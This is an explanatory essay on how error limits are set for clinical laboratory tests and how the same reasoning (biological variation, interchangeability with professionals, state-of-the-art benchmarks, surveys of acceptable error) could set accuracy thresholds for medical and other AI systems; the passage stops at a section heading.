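To measure natural variation, researchers take blood from the same volunteers at regular intervals and separate the variation due to the analyser from the variation in the volunteers themselves. The European Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine launched a public database of such studies in May 2019. By early 2024 it held more than 3,060 data sets from 581 studies, with pooled estimates for 185 substances and other measured quantities. The database calculates the limits automatically. Assessors grade each study from A to D on 14 points, such as how the researchers timed the samples.

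The quality of these studies affects the limits. Jonker, Aslan and colleagues (2020), in *Critical appraisal and meta-analysis of biological variation estimates for kidney related analytes*, reviewed 61 papers and gave only three an A and 48 a C. For creatinine, an older database had given a within-person variation of 5.9% and a between-person variation of 14.7%, close to the figures in the worked example. The new pooled estimates were 4.5% and 14.2%. Using them in the formula lowers the allowable total error from 8.8% to 7.4%, although neither the patients nor their treatment had changed.

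The estimate of between-person variation is also very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 7.0% to 17.4%, so the allowable bias for creatinine could be anywhere from about 2.1% to 4.5%.

Another difficulty is choosing whose variation to use. The pooled estimates come from healthy adults, but one study that Jonker and colleagues reviewed found much more variation in people with a transplanted kidney. A limit derived from those patients would be looser, even though they may most need an accurate result.

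### Triglycerides and sodium

The limit is easy to meet for triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. Jones and colleagues give a within-person variation of 19.7%, which allows an imprecision of 9.9%. The analytical variation across an entire country was below 3.5%, which adds less than 2% to the within-person variation. They conclude that any study calling for a more precise triglyceride test is probably wrong.

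Sodium, by contrast, varies within a person by only about 0.5%, so the desirable imprecision is 0.25% and the minimum standard is 0.38%. Current methods average about 0.5% and meet neither. Ceriotti and colleagues consider sodium suitable for this model because the body controls it strictly, but that control also makes the limits too low for current methods to meet.

Sodium tests may still be precise enough for patient care. When doctors treat moderately high sodium, they try to lower it by no more than about 0.3% an hour, because a faster fall can make the brain swell. They test every six hours, in which time the level may fall by nearly 2%, a change current methods can detect. If new evidence favoured hourly tests, these methods would not be precise enough. Jones and colleagues therefore treat the need for a better sodium test as a hypothesis to check in clinical studies.

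The two models can give very different limits for HbA1c. *Impact of analytical and biological variations on classification of diabetes* gives a within-person variation of 1.8%, which allows an imprecision of 0.9%. The methods it considers have an imprecision of 3.5%, or 2% at best. Yet most simulations and statistical studies of HbA1c allowed 2% to 5%. A variation-based limit can be much stricter or looser than patients need because the formula does not include how doctors use the result.

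### Adding two maximums

In 2011 Wytze Oosterhuis, a Dutch clinical chemist, pointed out that the formula for allowable total error adds the maximum bias to the maximum imprecision, although the two cannot occur together. In the model by Gowans and colleagues, a laboratory with more imprecision must have less bias. The limit of one quarter for bias therefore assumes no imprecision, and the limit of one half for imprecision assumes no bias.

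In the worked example, this does little harm as long as the laboratory respects each limit separately. A method at both limits, with a bias of 4.0% and an imprecision of 3%, puts 4.6% of healthy people above the upper reference limit. For potassium, which varies as much within people as between them, the same calculation gives more than 5%. But the allowable total error is a single figure, and a laboratory can use up all of it on one kind of error. If a method had no imprecision, its bias could reach 9.0%, which would put 8% of healthy people above the limit, more than three times the normal share. With no bias, its imprecision could reach 5.4%, which would add 35% to a patient's own scatter, compared with 12% at the 3% limit.

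For creatine kinase, an enzyme that leaks out of damaged muscle, Oosterhuis and Sandberg find that the formula allows a bias of up to 30.3%. Their own model allows 12.7% when doctors use the test for diagnosis and 9.0% for monitoring. They also object that the formula mixes these two uses, because its bias term comes from comparing a patient with a reference range and its imprecision term from comparing a patient with their own earlier results.

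Fraser and Hyltoft Petersen designed the formula for proficiency testing, which needs a single limit for both kinds of error, but that need doesn't justify making the limit as large as the sum of the two maximums. Fraser now considers such limits "outdated" and thinks laboratories should eliminate bias, according to a message that Sandberg and colleagues quote.

The main alternative is measurement uncertainty, in which the laboratory corrects any bias it knows of, then combines the imprecision with the remaining doubt about the correction. The allowable uncertainty is half the within-person variation, or 3% in the example. Doubling it gives a range of ±6% around the result that should contain the true value about 95% of the time. This limit doesn't use between-person variation, so it no longer depends on which population the researchers studied.

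The weakness is that laboratories often fail to remove bias, especially between methods from different manufacturers. Oosterhuis and colleagues acknowledge that error methods are simpler and more practical, although other sciences prefer uncertainty. Their task group suggested using total error for quality control, where the laboratory knows the true value, and uncertainty for patients' results, where nobody knows it.

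The uncertainty approach is attractive for AI because it implies that a developer who knows a system misses a certain kind of tumour should correct the fault rather than get an allowance for it.

### What varies in the cases an AI sees

The cases given to an AI system vary naturally too. A second X-ray taken a minute after the first shows the lungs at a slightly different angle and at a different point in the breath. A witness may tell the same story differently on another day. Even a perfect reader might draw different conclusions from two versions of the same case, because the evidence differs.

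The laboratory rule applies almost unchanged to AI systems that measure something. Suppose researchers record several ultrasound scans of a stable patient's heart in one week, and a panel estimates from each scan what share of its blood the heart pumps out per beat. Averaging many readings of each scan removes most of the scatter among readers. If the averages still vary by 4 percentage points from scan to scan, the AI may add a scatter of up to half that, or 2 points. Testers have to check this on repeat scans, because a system that always gives the same output for the same image would show no scatter if they ran it repeatedly on one scan.

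A system that assigns categories can also be judged against natural variation. Suppose a person's fasting glucose averages 6.7 mmol/L, just below the diabetes cut-off of 7.0. *Impact of analytical and biological variations on classification of diabetes* gives a within-person variation of 5.7%. At that level, a perfect test would put this person over the cut-off on 22% of days, and a test with an imprecision of 2.5% would do so on 24%. An AI that changed its answer only slightly more often than the patient's condition justified would meet the same standard.

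Unlike biological variation, disagreement among professionals does not reflect a change in the patient. If two radiologists look at the same X-ray and only one sees pneumonia, either one of them is wrong or the definition of pneumonia on an X-ray is too vague to settle the question. Similarly, if two analysers gave different results for the same tube of blood, a laboratory would attribute the difference to the analysers and would not use it to estimate biological variation.

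Researchers nevertheless tend to judge AI against the disagreement between professionals, probably because it is much easier to measure. For example, *Artificial intelligence fully automated analysis of handheld echocardiography in real‐world patients* used AI to analyse images from both handheld and full-size ultrasound machines, but judged its measurements against the disagreement between two human reports.

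### How much professionals disagree

*CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026) collected readings of 50,312 chest X-rays from 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries. Between 2 and 36 people read each of the images used to measure agreement. For a collapsed lung, which usually has a clear outline, agreement was 0.92 on the kappa scale. It was 0.70 for fractures and 0.30 for pneumonia. Overall agreement was 0.68 among second-year trainees and 0.79 among fully qualified radiologists.

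The lowest figure, 0.23, was for a catch-all category of problems with the lining of the lungs. Readers tended to name the specific problem instead of using the general label. Sharma and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement came from vague definitions, since agreement was high on some rare but distinctive findings. This matters for an error limit because better training can reduce mistakes, but it cannot provide a right answer where the profession has not defined one.

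Professionals also disagree with themselves. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) compared a fixed AI output with judgements that the same readers made of the same breast-tissue features under two different conditions. Overall agreement with the AI was 54.7% both times, but 19.6% of the 5,188 paired judgements switched between agreeing and disagreeing. Because the AI's output didn't change, all of the switching came from the readers. It wasn't visible in the overall rate because nearly equal numbers switched each way.

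Scientists who assess research show similar disagreement. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), expert scientists judged individual points that human and AI reviewers made about papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. Two scientists independently rated 908 of these points. They agreed 85.8% of the time on whether a point was correct, but only 59.9% of the time on how significant it was.

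The 85.8% agreement is less impressive than it looks because most points were correct. If two people each approve about 89% of points at random, they will agree about 80% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is only 0.28. Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance differently, is 0.82 for the same ratings. The usual label for agreement is "fair" at the first value and "almost perfect" at the second. Anyone who sets a limit based on professional agreement therefore has to specify the statistic first.

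### The interchangeability test

If two professionals often disagree, it may seem unfair to count every disagreement between an AI and a professional as the AI's error. Nancy Obuchowski of the Cleveland Clinic and her colleagues proposed a way round this in *Testing for interchangeability of imaging tests* (2014). Their test needs no reference standard. It compares how often a new method disagrees with the existing one with how often the existing method disagrees with itself. For an AI system that might replace a professional, the calculation is:

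**extra disagreement = disagreement between AI and professional − disagreement between two professionals**

Before the study, the researchers choose the largest extra disagreement they will accept. The AI is interchangeable with a professional if the extra disagreement they measure is below this margin, even after allowing for chance.

Imagine that three doctors and an AI each read the same 100 scans and say whether a disease is present:

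| Pair | Scans on which they disagree |
|---|---|
| Doctors A and B | 14 |
| Doctors A and C | 18 |
| Doctors B and C | 16 |
| AI and doctor A | 19 |
| AI and doctor B | 17 |
| AI and doctor C | 21 |

Out of 100 scans, two doctors disagree on 16 on average, and the AI disagrees with a doctor on 19. The extra disagreement is 3 percentage points, within the allowed margin of 5. But with so few scans, the 95% confidence interval could easily run from about −4 to +10 points, so the AI has not passed. If the rates stayed the same, the study would need roughly 1,100 scans to show that the extra disagreement was below 5 points.

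High agreement between two methods is not enough to show that they are interchangeable. In one of the 2014 examples, a partly automated measurement of heart valve size agreed with an expert's manual measurement 87.6% of the time. But the manual measurements agreed with one another even more often, so using the two methods interchangeably would have increased disagreement by 1.7% to 12.2%.

Omoumi and Obuchowski (2021), in *How to show that a new imaging method can replace a standard method*, warn against another shortcut, treating the lack of a statistically significant difference as proof of interchangeability. *Artificial intelligence for evaluation of magnetic resonance imaging-detected extramural vascular invasion*, on a sign that rectal cancer is spreading, compared senior radiologists' agreement with the AI to their agreement with mid-level radiologists. The difference was not significant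 (p = 0.074), but a small study can get that result even when the true difference is large, so it doesn't establish interchangeability.

The margin is usually a matter of opinion. In *Equivalence of Anteroposterior and Frog-Leg Lateral Radiographs in Measuring Acetabular Index*, a study of two ways to X-ray children's hips, the researchers agreed among themselves on a margin of 3 degrees. The test does not require the harm ratio, but someone still has to decide how much extra disagreement is acceptable.

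The test has the advantage of depending less on how people count errors. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), radiologists marked mistakes in reports by an AI and in the original human reports, and they often disagreed about which sentences were wrong. When the researchers counted errors by consensus, the share of AI reports with a critical error fell from 4.6% to 3.1%, but the gap between the AI and human reports stayed about the same.

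### Does this excuse the errors of inconsistent professions?

The test allows an AI more error where professionals are less consistent. It would set a stricter limit for collapsed lungs, which professionals identify more consistently, than for pneumonia, even though pneumonia can also be fatal. If a profession trained its members badly, the test would also allow more error from an AI that replaced them.

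Some arithmetic shows how serious this is. Suppose the task has two possible answers, every doctor is right with probability *p*, the AI is right with probability *x*, and their errors are independent. The AI then disagrees with a doctor at a rate of *p*(1 − *x*) + (1 − *p*)*x*. With a margin of 5 percentage points, the AI can pass with the following accuracy:

| Accuracy of each doctor | Two doctors disagree | Lowest accuracy at which the AI passes |
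|---|---|---|
| 98% | 4% | 93% |
| 90% | 18% | 84% |
| 80% | 32% | 72% |

The AI can make 8 more errors per 100 cases than doctors who are right 80% of the time. If the doctors are right 98% of the time, it can make 5 more, for a total of 7, which is over three times the doctors' 2. If the doctors were guessing, they would disagree with each other and with any AI half the time, so even an AI that was always wrong would pass.

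The test can also miss the errors that matter most. In the example with 100 scans, the doctors are unanimous on 76, and the AI could contradict all three of them on 9 of those and still pass, even though all 9 might be missed diseases. A system that always gave the majority's answer would disagree with an average doctor on only 8 scans, so it would pass easily while repeating every mistake that most doctors make. Omoumi and Obuchowski state that agreement between readers does not show whether they are right.

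Sharma and colleagues' study gives reason not to rely on disagreement rates alone when setting limits. Radiologists disagreed with each other in 31.8% of judgements, and three AI models disagreed with radiologists in 32.3%. The researchers collected these figures to find out whether disagreement can be predicted from an image, not to test interchangeability, but the models appear to be about as consistent with radiologists as radiologists are with one another. Yet when other radiologists rated the reasoning without knowing its source, they gave the human readings 4.88 out of 5 for factual accuracy and the models 3.83 to 4.19. One of the models, MedGemma 1.5, also reported abnormalities every time the researchers asked it to interpret an X-ray without giving it one, which no radiologist would do. Newer models have overtaken all three, but they could have the same disagreement rate and still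 have similar faults.

Laboratories have met this problem before. In the 1970s Ernest Cotlove and colleagues criticised Tonks's rule, which sets the limit at a quarter of the reference range, as circular. The range includes the analyser's scatter, so a worse analyser gets a looser limit. Oosterhuis and Sandberg knowingly accept some of this circularity in their modified model, which counts the scatter present when the laboratory set its reference range. For sodium, this raises the allowable imprecision for diagnosis from 0.54% to 1.34%. They justify the change as a way to keep existing reference ranges valid, and treat whether the test is good enough for patients as a separate decision.

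The same division of labour is probably the best reply to the objection for AI. Patients already face the disagreement among professionals, since their diagnosis may depend on who is on duty. Replacing one of those professionals with an interchangeable AI need not worsen patients' chances of a correct diagnosis on average. This is a reasonable argument for allowing the replacement, but it does not show that the current error rate is tolerable. It also does not account for the possibility that an AI makes the same mistakes in every hospital, while individual doctors' mistakes vary.

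Researchers can make the test stricter by applying it separately to cases that turned out to be serious, and by counting how often the AI contradicts a unanimous panel. Omoumi and Obuchowski also require a new method to be interchangeable with the old one for every kind of information the old one supplies, so an AI that matched radiologists on pneumonia but never mentioned lung tumours would fail.

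Researchers could also ask professionals who disagree to discuss and review the case. If one of them then says "I missed that", the disagreement came from a mistake and should not loosen the limit. If they understand each other's reasons and still disagree, the case may have no agreed answer, and there is little point in demanding one from an AI. Where a biopsy or the patient's later course can show the correct answer, it should replace the comparison with professionals.

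Limits based on professional disagreement can be looser than laboratory limits based on biological variation. An analyser's error adds to the patient's natural variation, so it has to be much smaller than that variation. An AI that replaces a radiologist also replaces the radiologist's error, so the interchangeability test allows the AI's error to be about as large. The stricter laboratory rule fits better when the AI adds error instead of replacing a doctor's, for example when it measures a tumour and a doctor then interprets the measurement.

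### When a second opinion helps more than a better system

The same formulas show when to stop improving the instrument. A triglyceride result has a total scatter of √(19.7² + 3.5²) = 20.0%. A perfect analyser would reduce this only to 19.7%, but averaging two samples taken on different days would reduce it to 14.1%. Jones and colleagues therefore recommend more samples when doctors need a steadier result. A second sample helps more than a perfect analyser whenever the analyser's imprecision is smaller than the within-person variation. For sodium the two are about equal, so both remedies would help about equally.

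With X-rays, the equivalent of a second sample is a second image. Sharma and colleagues found that readers expressed uncertainty in 84.1% of readings of poor-quality images, compared with 44.2% for good ones. Neither a better reader nor a second reader can recover information that a blurred image doesn't contain.

A second opinion helps when readers make different mistakes on the same evidence. Suppose three readers are each wrong in 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in only 2.8%, which is better than a single system that is wrong in 5%. But if all three get the same 6% of cases wrong and their other errors are independent, the majority is wrong in 6.5%, and the single system does better. An organisation therefore needs to know how far the readers' errors overlap, which their individual accuracy doesn't show.

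A second reader can be useful without being better than the first. *Large Mammography Study Suggests AI is Equivalent to Radiologists for Double Reading* (Hall, 2023) describes a study of 55,581 women at a Swedish hospital, separate from the MASAI trial. According to HealthDay's *Use of AI Plus One Radiologist Noninferior for Detecting Breast Cancer* (2023), two radiologists found 250 cancers and the AI alone found 246. All three together found 269, because the AI found some cancers that both radiologists had missed.

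Adding readers usually adds false alarms if a flag from any one of them is enough. In the earlier example of 10,000 scans, the doctors had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%. A second reader of the same accuracy, with independent errors, would cut the missed diseases from 30 to between 4 and 5 but raise the false alarms from 980 to 1,862. Total harm would fall from 2,480 units to 2,087 if a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, but rise from 1,580 to 1,952 if a miss is as bad as 20.

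## Limits set by what current laboratories, professionals and systems achieve

A laboratory often has no outcome study and no reliable figure for biological variation, but it can nearly always find out how well other laboratories perform. The third Milan model bases its limit on that performance. The limit can be what the best available method achieves or, in an example Jones and colleagues give, what 80% of laboratories achieve. The stricter limit pushes all manufacturers to improve, while the 80% limit pushes only those with the worst methods.

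### How comparisons between laboratories yield a limit

The data come from proficiency testing. *Compliance to specifications in an external quality assurance program* describes the usual steps. The organisers group the results by method and instrument, as long as a group has more than ten results. They remove any result more than 3 standard deviations from its group's mean, recalculate the mean and standard deviation, and repeat until no such results remain. The distance of each remaining result from the target value is an estimate of its total error. The organisers can then count how many results meet an existing limit. To derive a state-of-the-art limit, they instead choose the share of results that should pass and find the error that this share stays within.

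Suppose the results follow a bell curve centred on the target, with a standard deviation of 3%. Then 80% of them are within 3.8% of the target, 95% are within 5.9%, and 99.7% are within 9%. The organiser could use the same data to justify a limit of 3.8% or 9%, depending on how many laboratories it is willing to fail.

This method also works for mistakes that people can only count. *Evaluation of 18 quality indicators from the external quality assurance preanalytical programme* (Caballero, Gómez-Rioja and colleagues, 2022) reports how often Spanish laboratories rejected blood samples. From 2014 to 2017, the median laboratory rejected 0.72% of serum samples because red cells had burst. The best quarter rejected 0.22% or less, and three quarters rejected 1.79% or less. The programme calls these three figures the desirable, optimum and minimum specifications, respectively.

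It recalculates them every two years and adopts new ones if performance has clearly improved. By 2018–2019 the median had fallen to 0.48%, so a laboratory that stayed at 0.6% would no longer have met the desirable specification. Over the same period, the rate that 90% of laboratories stayed within rose from 2.9% to 3.4%. A limit based on the median doesn't show that the worst laboratories got worse while the typical one improved.

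### How the United States revised its limits

About 36,000 US laboratories must take part in proficiency testing under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA). According to Westgard, regulators developed the original limits in the late 1980s from the spread of proficiency test results, often using the group's mean plus or minus 3 standard deviations, and published them in 1992. Testing programmes switched to revised limits only in January 2025, after methods had improved greatly. Westgard's *2025 CLIA Acceptance Limits for Proficiency Testing* shows, for example, that the limit for the liver enzyme alkaline phosphatase fell from 30% to 20%.

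*Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Proficiency Testing Regulations* (2022) explains how the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) revised its error limits. CMS considered outcome studies the best basis but had none to use, so it started from biological variation. Testing programmes then regraded two years of real results under several possible limits, and CMS looked for limits that 1% to 2% of laboratories would fail to meet on any one sample.

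Biological variation data existed for 53 of the tests with percentage limits. For 34, the proposed limit was at least as tight as biological variation required. For the other 19, current methods could not have met such a limit, so CMS chose a looser one. When commenters objected that some estimates of biological variation were wrong, CMS replied that better estimates would not have changed its limits, because it had checked every limit against actual performance. In practice, then, the limits are largely based on what current methods can achieve.

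CMS proposed an allowable error limit of 10% for HbA1c. Many commenters wanted 6% and some wanted 5%. After another round of simulations, CMS settled on 8%, partly because many testing programmes send out processed blood, which some methods measure less accurately than patients' blood. A tight limit might therefore fail laboratories whose patient results are fine. The College of American Pathologists (CAP), which runs a large testing programme, told its laboratories that it now grades HbA1c twice, at 8% for the federal rule and at 6% for its own.

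The difference between 6% and 8% matters for a patient halfway between good and poor control. US laboratories report HbA1c on a scale where good control ends at 7.0, poor control begins at 8.0, and this patient is at 7.5. An error of 8% gives 6.9 or 8.1, which puts the patient in the wrong group, while an error of 6% gives 7.05 or 7.95, which does not. (The outcome-based limit of 9.4% for the same patient refers to mmol/mol. That scale has a different zero, so the percentages are not comparable.)

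For LDL cholesterol, commenters asked for a limit of 12%, the accuracy target of a national cholesterol programme, but CMS kept its proposed 20% after simulating both. For lead in blood, CMS put patients' needs first. The old limit allowed an error of 4 micrograms per decilitre at low levels, so a laboratory could report a child's true level of 5 as anything from 1 to 9 and still pass. The new limit of 2 narrows the range to 3 to 7. One commenter warned that some devices would fail. CMS answered that laboratories could switch to better methods and that it expected manufacturers to improve the poor ones.

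Passing is easier than the limits suggest. A laboratory receives five samples three times a year and for most tests needs four acceptable results out of five. If one in five of its results is unacceptable, it still has about a 74% chance of passing each round. CMS raised the pass mark from 80% to 100% for unexpected antibodies in blood for transfusion, because a missed antibody can cause a dangerous reaction. CMS also stresses that laboratories must not treat these limits as performance goals, although commenters reported that some do.

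### What is achievable and what patients need

*Analytical Sigma metrics* compares the allowable error limits for chloride, one of the salts in blood. The limit is 5% in the US, 8% in Germany, and 3% in Australia for levels above 100 mmol/L. Patients in Germany presumably need chloride measured as accurately as patients in Australia do. The limits differ partly because programmes that only educate laboratories can set stricter limits than programmes that penalise them.

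A more serious problem is that most programmes compare each laboratory with others that use the same method. The two commercial HDL cholesterol methods described earlier read about 20% too low in some patients. A laboratory using one of them could agree with its peers and pass, because they would all share the bias. An AI developer who compares a new model only with similar models also risks missing errors they all share.

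The state of the art can also be better than necessary. A laboratory whose triglyceride test is less precise than most may fail a limit based on the state of the art, even though the extra scatter in its results is tiny compared with how much a patient's own triglyceride level varies.

### Consulting all three models

Ceriotti and colleagues had proposed assigning each test to one of the three Milan models. Jones and colleagues argued in 2024 that laboratories should look at the evidence under all three for every test, even if one of them supplies the final number, because each can show that a limit from another is pointless or impossible:

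| What the evidence shows | What happens to the limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement scatter is already small beside natural variation | An outcome study should not tighten it further | Triglycerides |
| No current method can meet it | Routine laboratories get a looser one, and the strict one becomes a goal for manufacturers | Sodium |
| An existing strict limit has driven improvement | Anyone who changes it should consider that history | HbA1c |
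| Doctors use the test for several purposes | The strictest applies, unless laboratories can separate the uses | Cortisol |
| Handling the sample adds unavoidable error | The analysis may have to be more precise to compensate | Any unstable substance |

This is sensible, and it would have exposed the compromise behind the 8% limit for HbA1c. Experts still have to judge which evidence is best and most relevant.

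*Paper to Pixels* describes a framework by Federico Cabitza and colleagues for setting a "minimum acceptable accuracy" for medical AI. The framework takes into account how critical the task is, how well people do it, and what margin of error clinical practice accepts.

Jones and colleagues say that a routine limit for a laboratory test must be achievable with current methods, but this requirement should not carry over to AI. Hospitals have to measure sodium, so they need a limit that some analyser can meet, but they don't have to use an AI system. In the earlier example of 10,000 scans, an AI with a specificity of 85% needed a sensitivity of 90% to do no more harm than the doctors. If the best available system with that specificity reaches only 87%, the hospital should keep its doctors and leave the limit at 90%. If the best reaches 97%, then 90% is still tolerable, but a system that only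 just meets the limit would miss 14 more cases of disease than the best one, so the hospital should have a good reason for choosing it.

### Which professional, and which AI?

For AI, the state of the art could mean an average professional, the best professional, whoever is actually available, an earlier device or the best current AI. These standards can differ widely. *Acute Coronary Syndrome Risk Prediction Using Portable Cable-Free ECG Device* reports how well individual readers recognised acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart, from an electrocardiogram (ECG) alone. Their sensitivity ranged from 67% to 98% and their specificity from 40% to 90%. An AI with 85% sensitivity and 70% specificity would do better than the worst reader on each measure and worse than the best. "The best reader" is also ambiguous, because a reader who flags more ECGs usually gains sensitivity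 and loses specificity. An AI required to match the top figure on both measures might need a combination that no reader achieved.

Average performance is the easiest benchmark to obtain. *Identifying the diagnostic utility of artificial intelligence for elbow effusion detection*, a meta-analysis, reports that AI detected fluid in injured elbows with a sensitivity of 92.7%, compared with 94.8% for physicians, including trainees. The difference is not statistically significant, but the confidence interval for the AI runs from 75% to 98%, so the AI could be much less sensitive than the average physician.

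Whether an AI is acceptable in emergency care depends on whom it is compared with. *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department* compared AI-assisted readings with physicians' readings for a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. Sensitivity was 96.7% with AI and 68.3% for the physicians, while specificity was 75.9% with AI and 84.5% for the physicians. If one patient in ten has such a heart attack, the AI-assisted readings do less harm as long as a missed one is more than 2.7 times as bad as a false alarm, which almost everyone would accept. But two expert physicians had supplied the correct answers, so no AI could have outperformed them in this study, and a hospital that required AI to beat experts would have had to reject this system.

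*External validation of an artificial intelligence–based ECG algorithm for the early diagnosis* tested another model on patients with a suspected heart attack. The model was better than one risk score but worse than a troponin blood test, physicians' overall judgement and another risk score. It would therefore improve on current practice in a clinic that has only the weaker score, but would be a poor replacement for a hospital's usual assessment. A hospital might still use the model alongside that assessment, since adding it to the blood test improved accuracy. When used to rule out heart attacks, the model had a sensitivity of about 97.5%, below the 99% that emergency physicians seem to expect.

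Sometimes no professional is available. US public defenders, who represent people who can't afford a lawyer, may receive twelve streams of video in a case that would once have had a single dashcam recording. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) explains that an AI that searches the footage may miss decisive evidence, but checking its work means watching the hours of video it was supposed to save lawyers from watching. The AI may look unacceptable compared with an attentive lawyer but still be a large improvement over leaving the footage unwatched, provided lawyers don't skip recordings they would otherwise have watched.

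Lawyers would also struggle to calculate their profession's average error rate. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) calls for measured error rates for each legal task and notes a lack of studies comparing AI with lawyers. Without such studies, a law firm can't know whether an AI that misreads 3% of precedents is more or less accurate than its staff.

The unaided professional is also becoming an outdated benchmark. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 assessments of ear images. After seeing an AI's advice, they corrected 384 errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. Where clinicians already use such a tool, a new system should have to outperform clinicians using it.

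How well dermatologists want AI to perform depends on the task. Partridge, Janda and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, surveyed 122 Australian dermatologists and trainees, about 16% of those invited. For AI that supports a dermatologist's diagnosis, 52% wanted it to be at least as good as the best dermatologist. For melanoma screening by health workers who are not specialists, 38% did. This difference makes sense if the AI has to improve on whoever is using it. However, non-specialists probably catch fewer of the AI's errors than dermatologists do, which is a reason to require more of the AI they use.

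Regulators often compare a new device with one already on the market, so small allowed losses in performance can add up. If each new device may be 2 percentage points less sensitive than the one it replaces, five replacements could lower sensitivity from 90% to 80%, even though no single loss looks serious.

The professional who is actually available is usually the right benchmark for a minimum limit, because that is who the patient or client would otherwise get. The best professional and the best current AI are more useful as goals, or for choosing between systems that all meet the minimum.

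### When the state of the art keeps moving

The original CLIA limits lasted about three decades, which would be far too long for AI. Suppose the best system for some task has an error rate of 8%, regulators make that the limit, and the best rate then halves every year. After three years, the limit would allow eight times as many errors as the best system makes.

If the limit instead followed the best system, a hospital would have to replace its AI every year and test the new one, even though the old one was no worse than when the hospital approved it. Each replacement would also bring less benefit than the last. Cutting the error rate from 8% to 4% prevents 40 errors per 1,000 cases, but cutting it from 1% to 0.5% prevents only 5. A fixed minimum based on harm, with a scheduled review like the Spanish programme's, avoids both problems. Reviewers can then decide whether a better system would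 prevent enough harm to justify switching.

### The error rates people say they would accept

Some surveys measure directly how much error people would accept from AI. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023), in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, describe a hospital in Copenhagen that began using AI to sort patients with possible knee osteoarthritis. The team had planned the workflow for almost a year, but tried to work out how many errors to accept only after the AI misclassified the first patient.

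At a radiology department meeting in February 2022, radiologists, radiographers, secretaries and administrators said what error rate they would accept in knee osteoarthritis reports from radiologists and reporting radiographers, and then from AI models. Answers from 44 people averaged 11.3% for humans and 6.8% for AI. In an earlier validation, the AI's error rate had been 13%, and human readers had disagreed with experts in 10% to 14% of cases. The staff's limit for AI was therefore lower than either the AI or the humans had achieved.

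The survey is too small and informal to supply a limit. Lenskjold and colleagues excluded a 45th person, who accepted 30% error from humans and 80% from AI. Including that person would raise the average for AI to 8.4%. Answers varied so much that the standard deviation for AI, 8.8%, was larger than the average. Everyone answered the question about humans first, which may have influenced their answer about AI, and neither question distinguished serious mistakes from minor ones.

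A larger Swedish survey found the same preference. *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* (Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey sent to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 members of the public, of whom 45% and 31% replied. In one scenario, a nurse assesses patients with chest pain and correctly refers 84 of 100 emergencies. Physicians wanted AI to refer 95, and the public wanted all 100. The nurse also refers 66 of every 100 patients who don't need referral, and both groups wanted AI to reduce this to 50. No test can prove that an AI will never miss an emergency, so nobody could confirm that one met the public's limit.

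People seem to care less about who makes the mistakes when they choose between complete services. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, patients with an eye disease ranked different arrangements for making these decisions. The error rate and a second check mattered most, and it mattered little whether a human or an AI made the decision. Patients valued an AI checker almost as much as a human one. Accuracy also mattered most in a US survey reported in Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (2026), although a clinician's presence made people 18.4% more likely to choose an AI-assisted visit. People may therefore demand a stricter limit for AI partly because they are asked about its errors separately from the rest of the service.

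### Should AI face a stricter limit?

In *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, Swedish women forgave radiologists' mistakes more readily than an AI's because they expected humans to err but technology to work. That doesn't justify the attitude, since a missed cancer is equally dangerous whether a radiologist or an AI misses it. A better reason, which two of the women gave, is that an AI's errors are systematic and could affect many patients at once.

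Shared errors matter when patients rely on second opinions. If two doctors each miss 10% of cases independently, both miss only 1%, so an AI that replaced both and missed the same cases both times would need a miss rate of no more than 1% to keep these patients as safe as before. Patients who get only one opinion never had this protection, so they don't lose it. A developer can correct a shared fault everywhere at once, but only after someone has found it.

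An AI may also fail on cases that professionals find easy. *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists* (2022) describes a system that misread 14 of 148 X-rays that more than 90% of radiologists had read correctly. That system is old, but the measure is still useful. A separate limit on such errors would address the problem more directly than a lower overall error rate.

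Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues mention that AI might need to be more accurate where people cannot contest its decisions. Suppose caseworkers in a benefits office get 5% of decisions wrong and appeals correct 40% of those errors, leaving 3% of all decisions wrong. If appeals correct only 10% of an AI's errors, perhaps because nobody can explain its decisions, the AI's error rate before appeal must be no higher than 3.3% to match that. The same reasoning applies when professionals check AI less carefully than they would check a colleague. If the office made AI decisions as easy to appeal as caseworkers' decisions, it could use the same limit for both.

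Accountability is a weaker reason for a lower error rate. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (2026) reports that people want more accuracy from AI at work than in private life, and suggests that greater accountability is one reason. A patient can complain about a doctor or sue, but may not know whom to blame for an AI's mistake. But halving the error rate doesn't help the patients who are still harmed. They need someone to be liable, and the law can make someone liable whatever the error limit is.

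The argument for holding AI and humans to the same limit is that a stricter limit for AI also hurts people. Under the Danish staff's answers, a hospital would reject an AI with a 9% error rate while accepting humans with 11.3%, which means 23 extra errors per 1,000 patients. A hospital short of radiologists would also keep patients waiting. Lenskjold and colleagues conclude that AI does not necessarily need a lower limit if it maintains reasonable standards and helps understaffed departments. *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* likewise notes that even modest accuracy can be valuable if it gives more people access to care.

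The fairest rule is probably to allow the same amount of harm to reach patients or clients whether a human or an AI makes the decision. The AI's error rate then has to be lower than a human's where its mistakes are harder to catch or correct, and can be the same or higher where other people check its work or where the alternative is a long wait.

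## How accuracy thresholds for AI are set today

Before adopting an AI system, few organisations work out how much harm its errors would do. Most rely on a threshold somebody else chose, which may be a fixed sensitivity, similarity to an earlier product, or a legal standard with no numerical limit.

### Fixed goals for sensitivity and specificity

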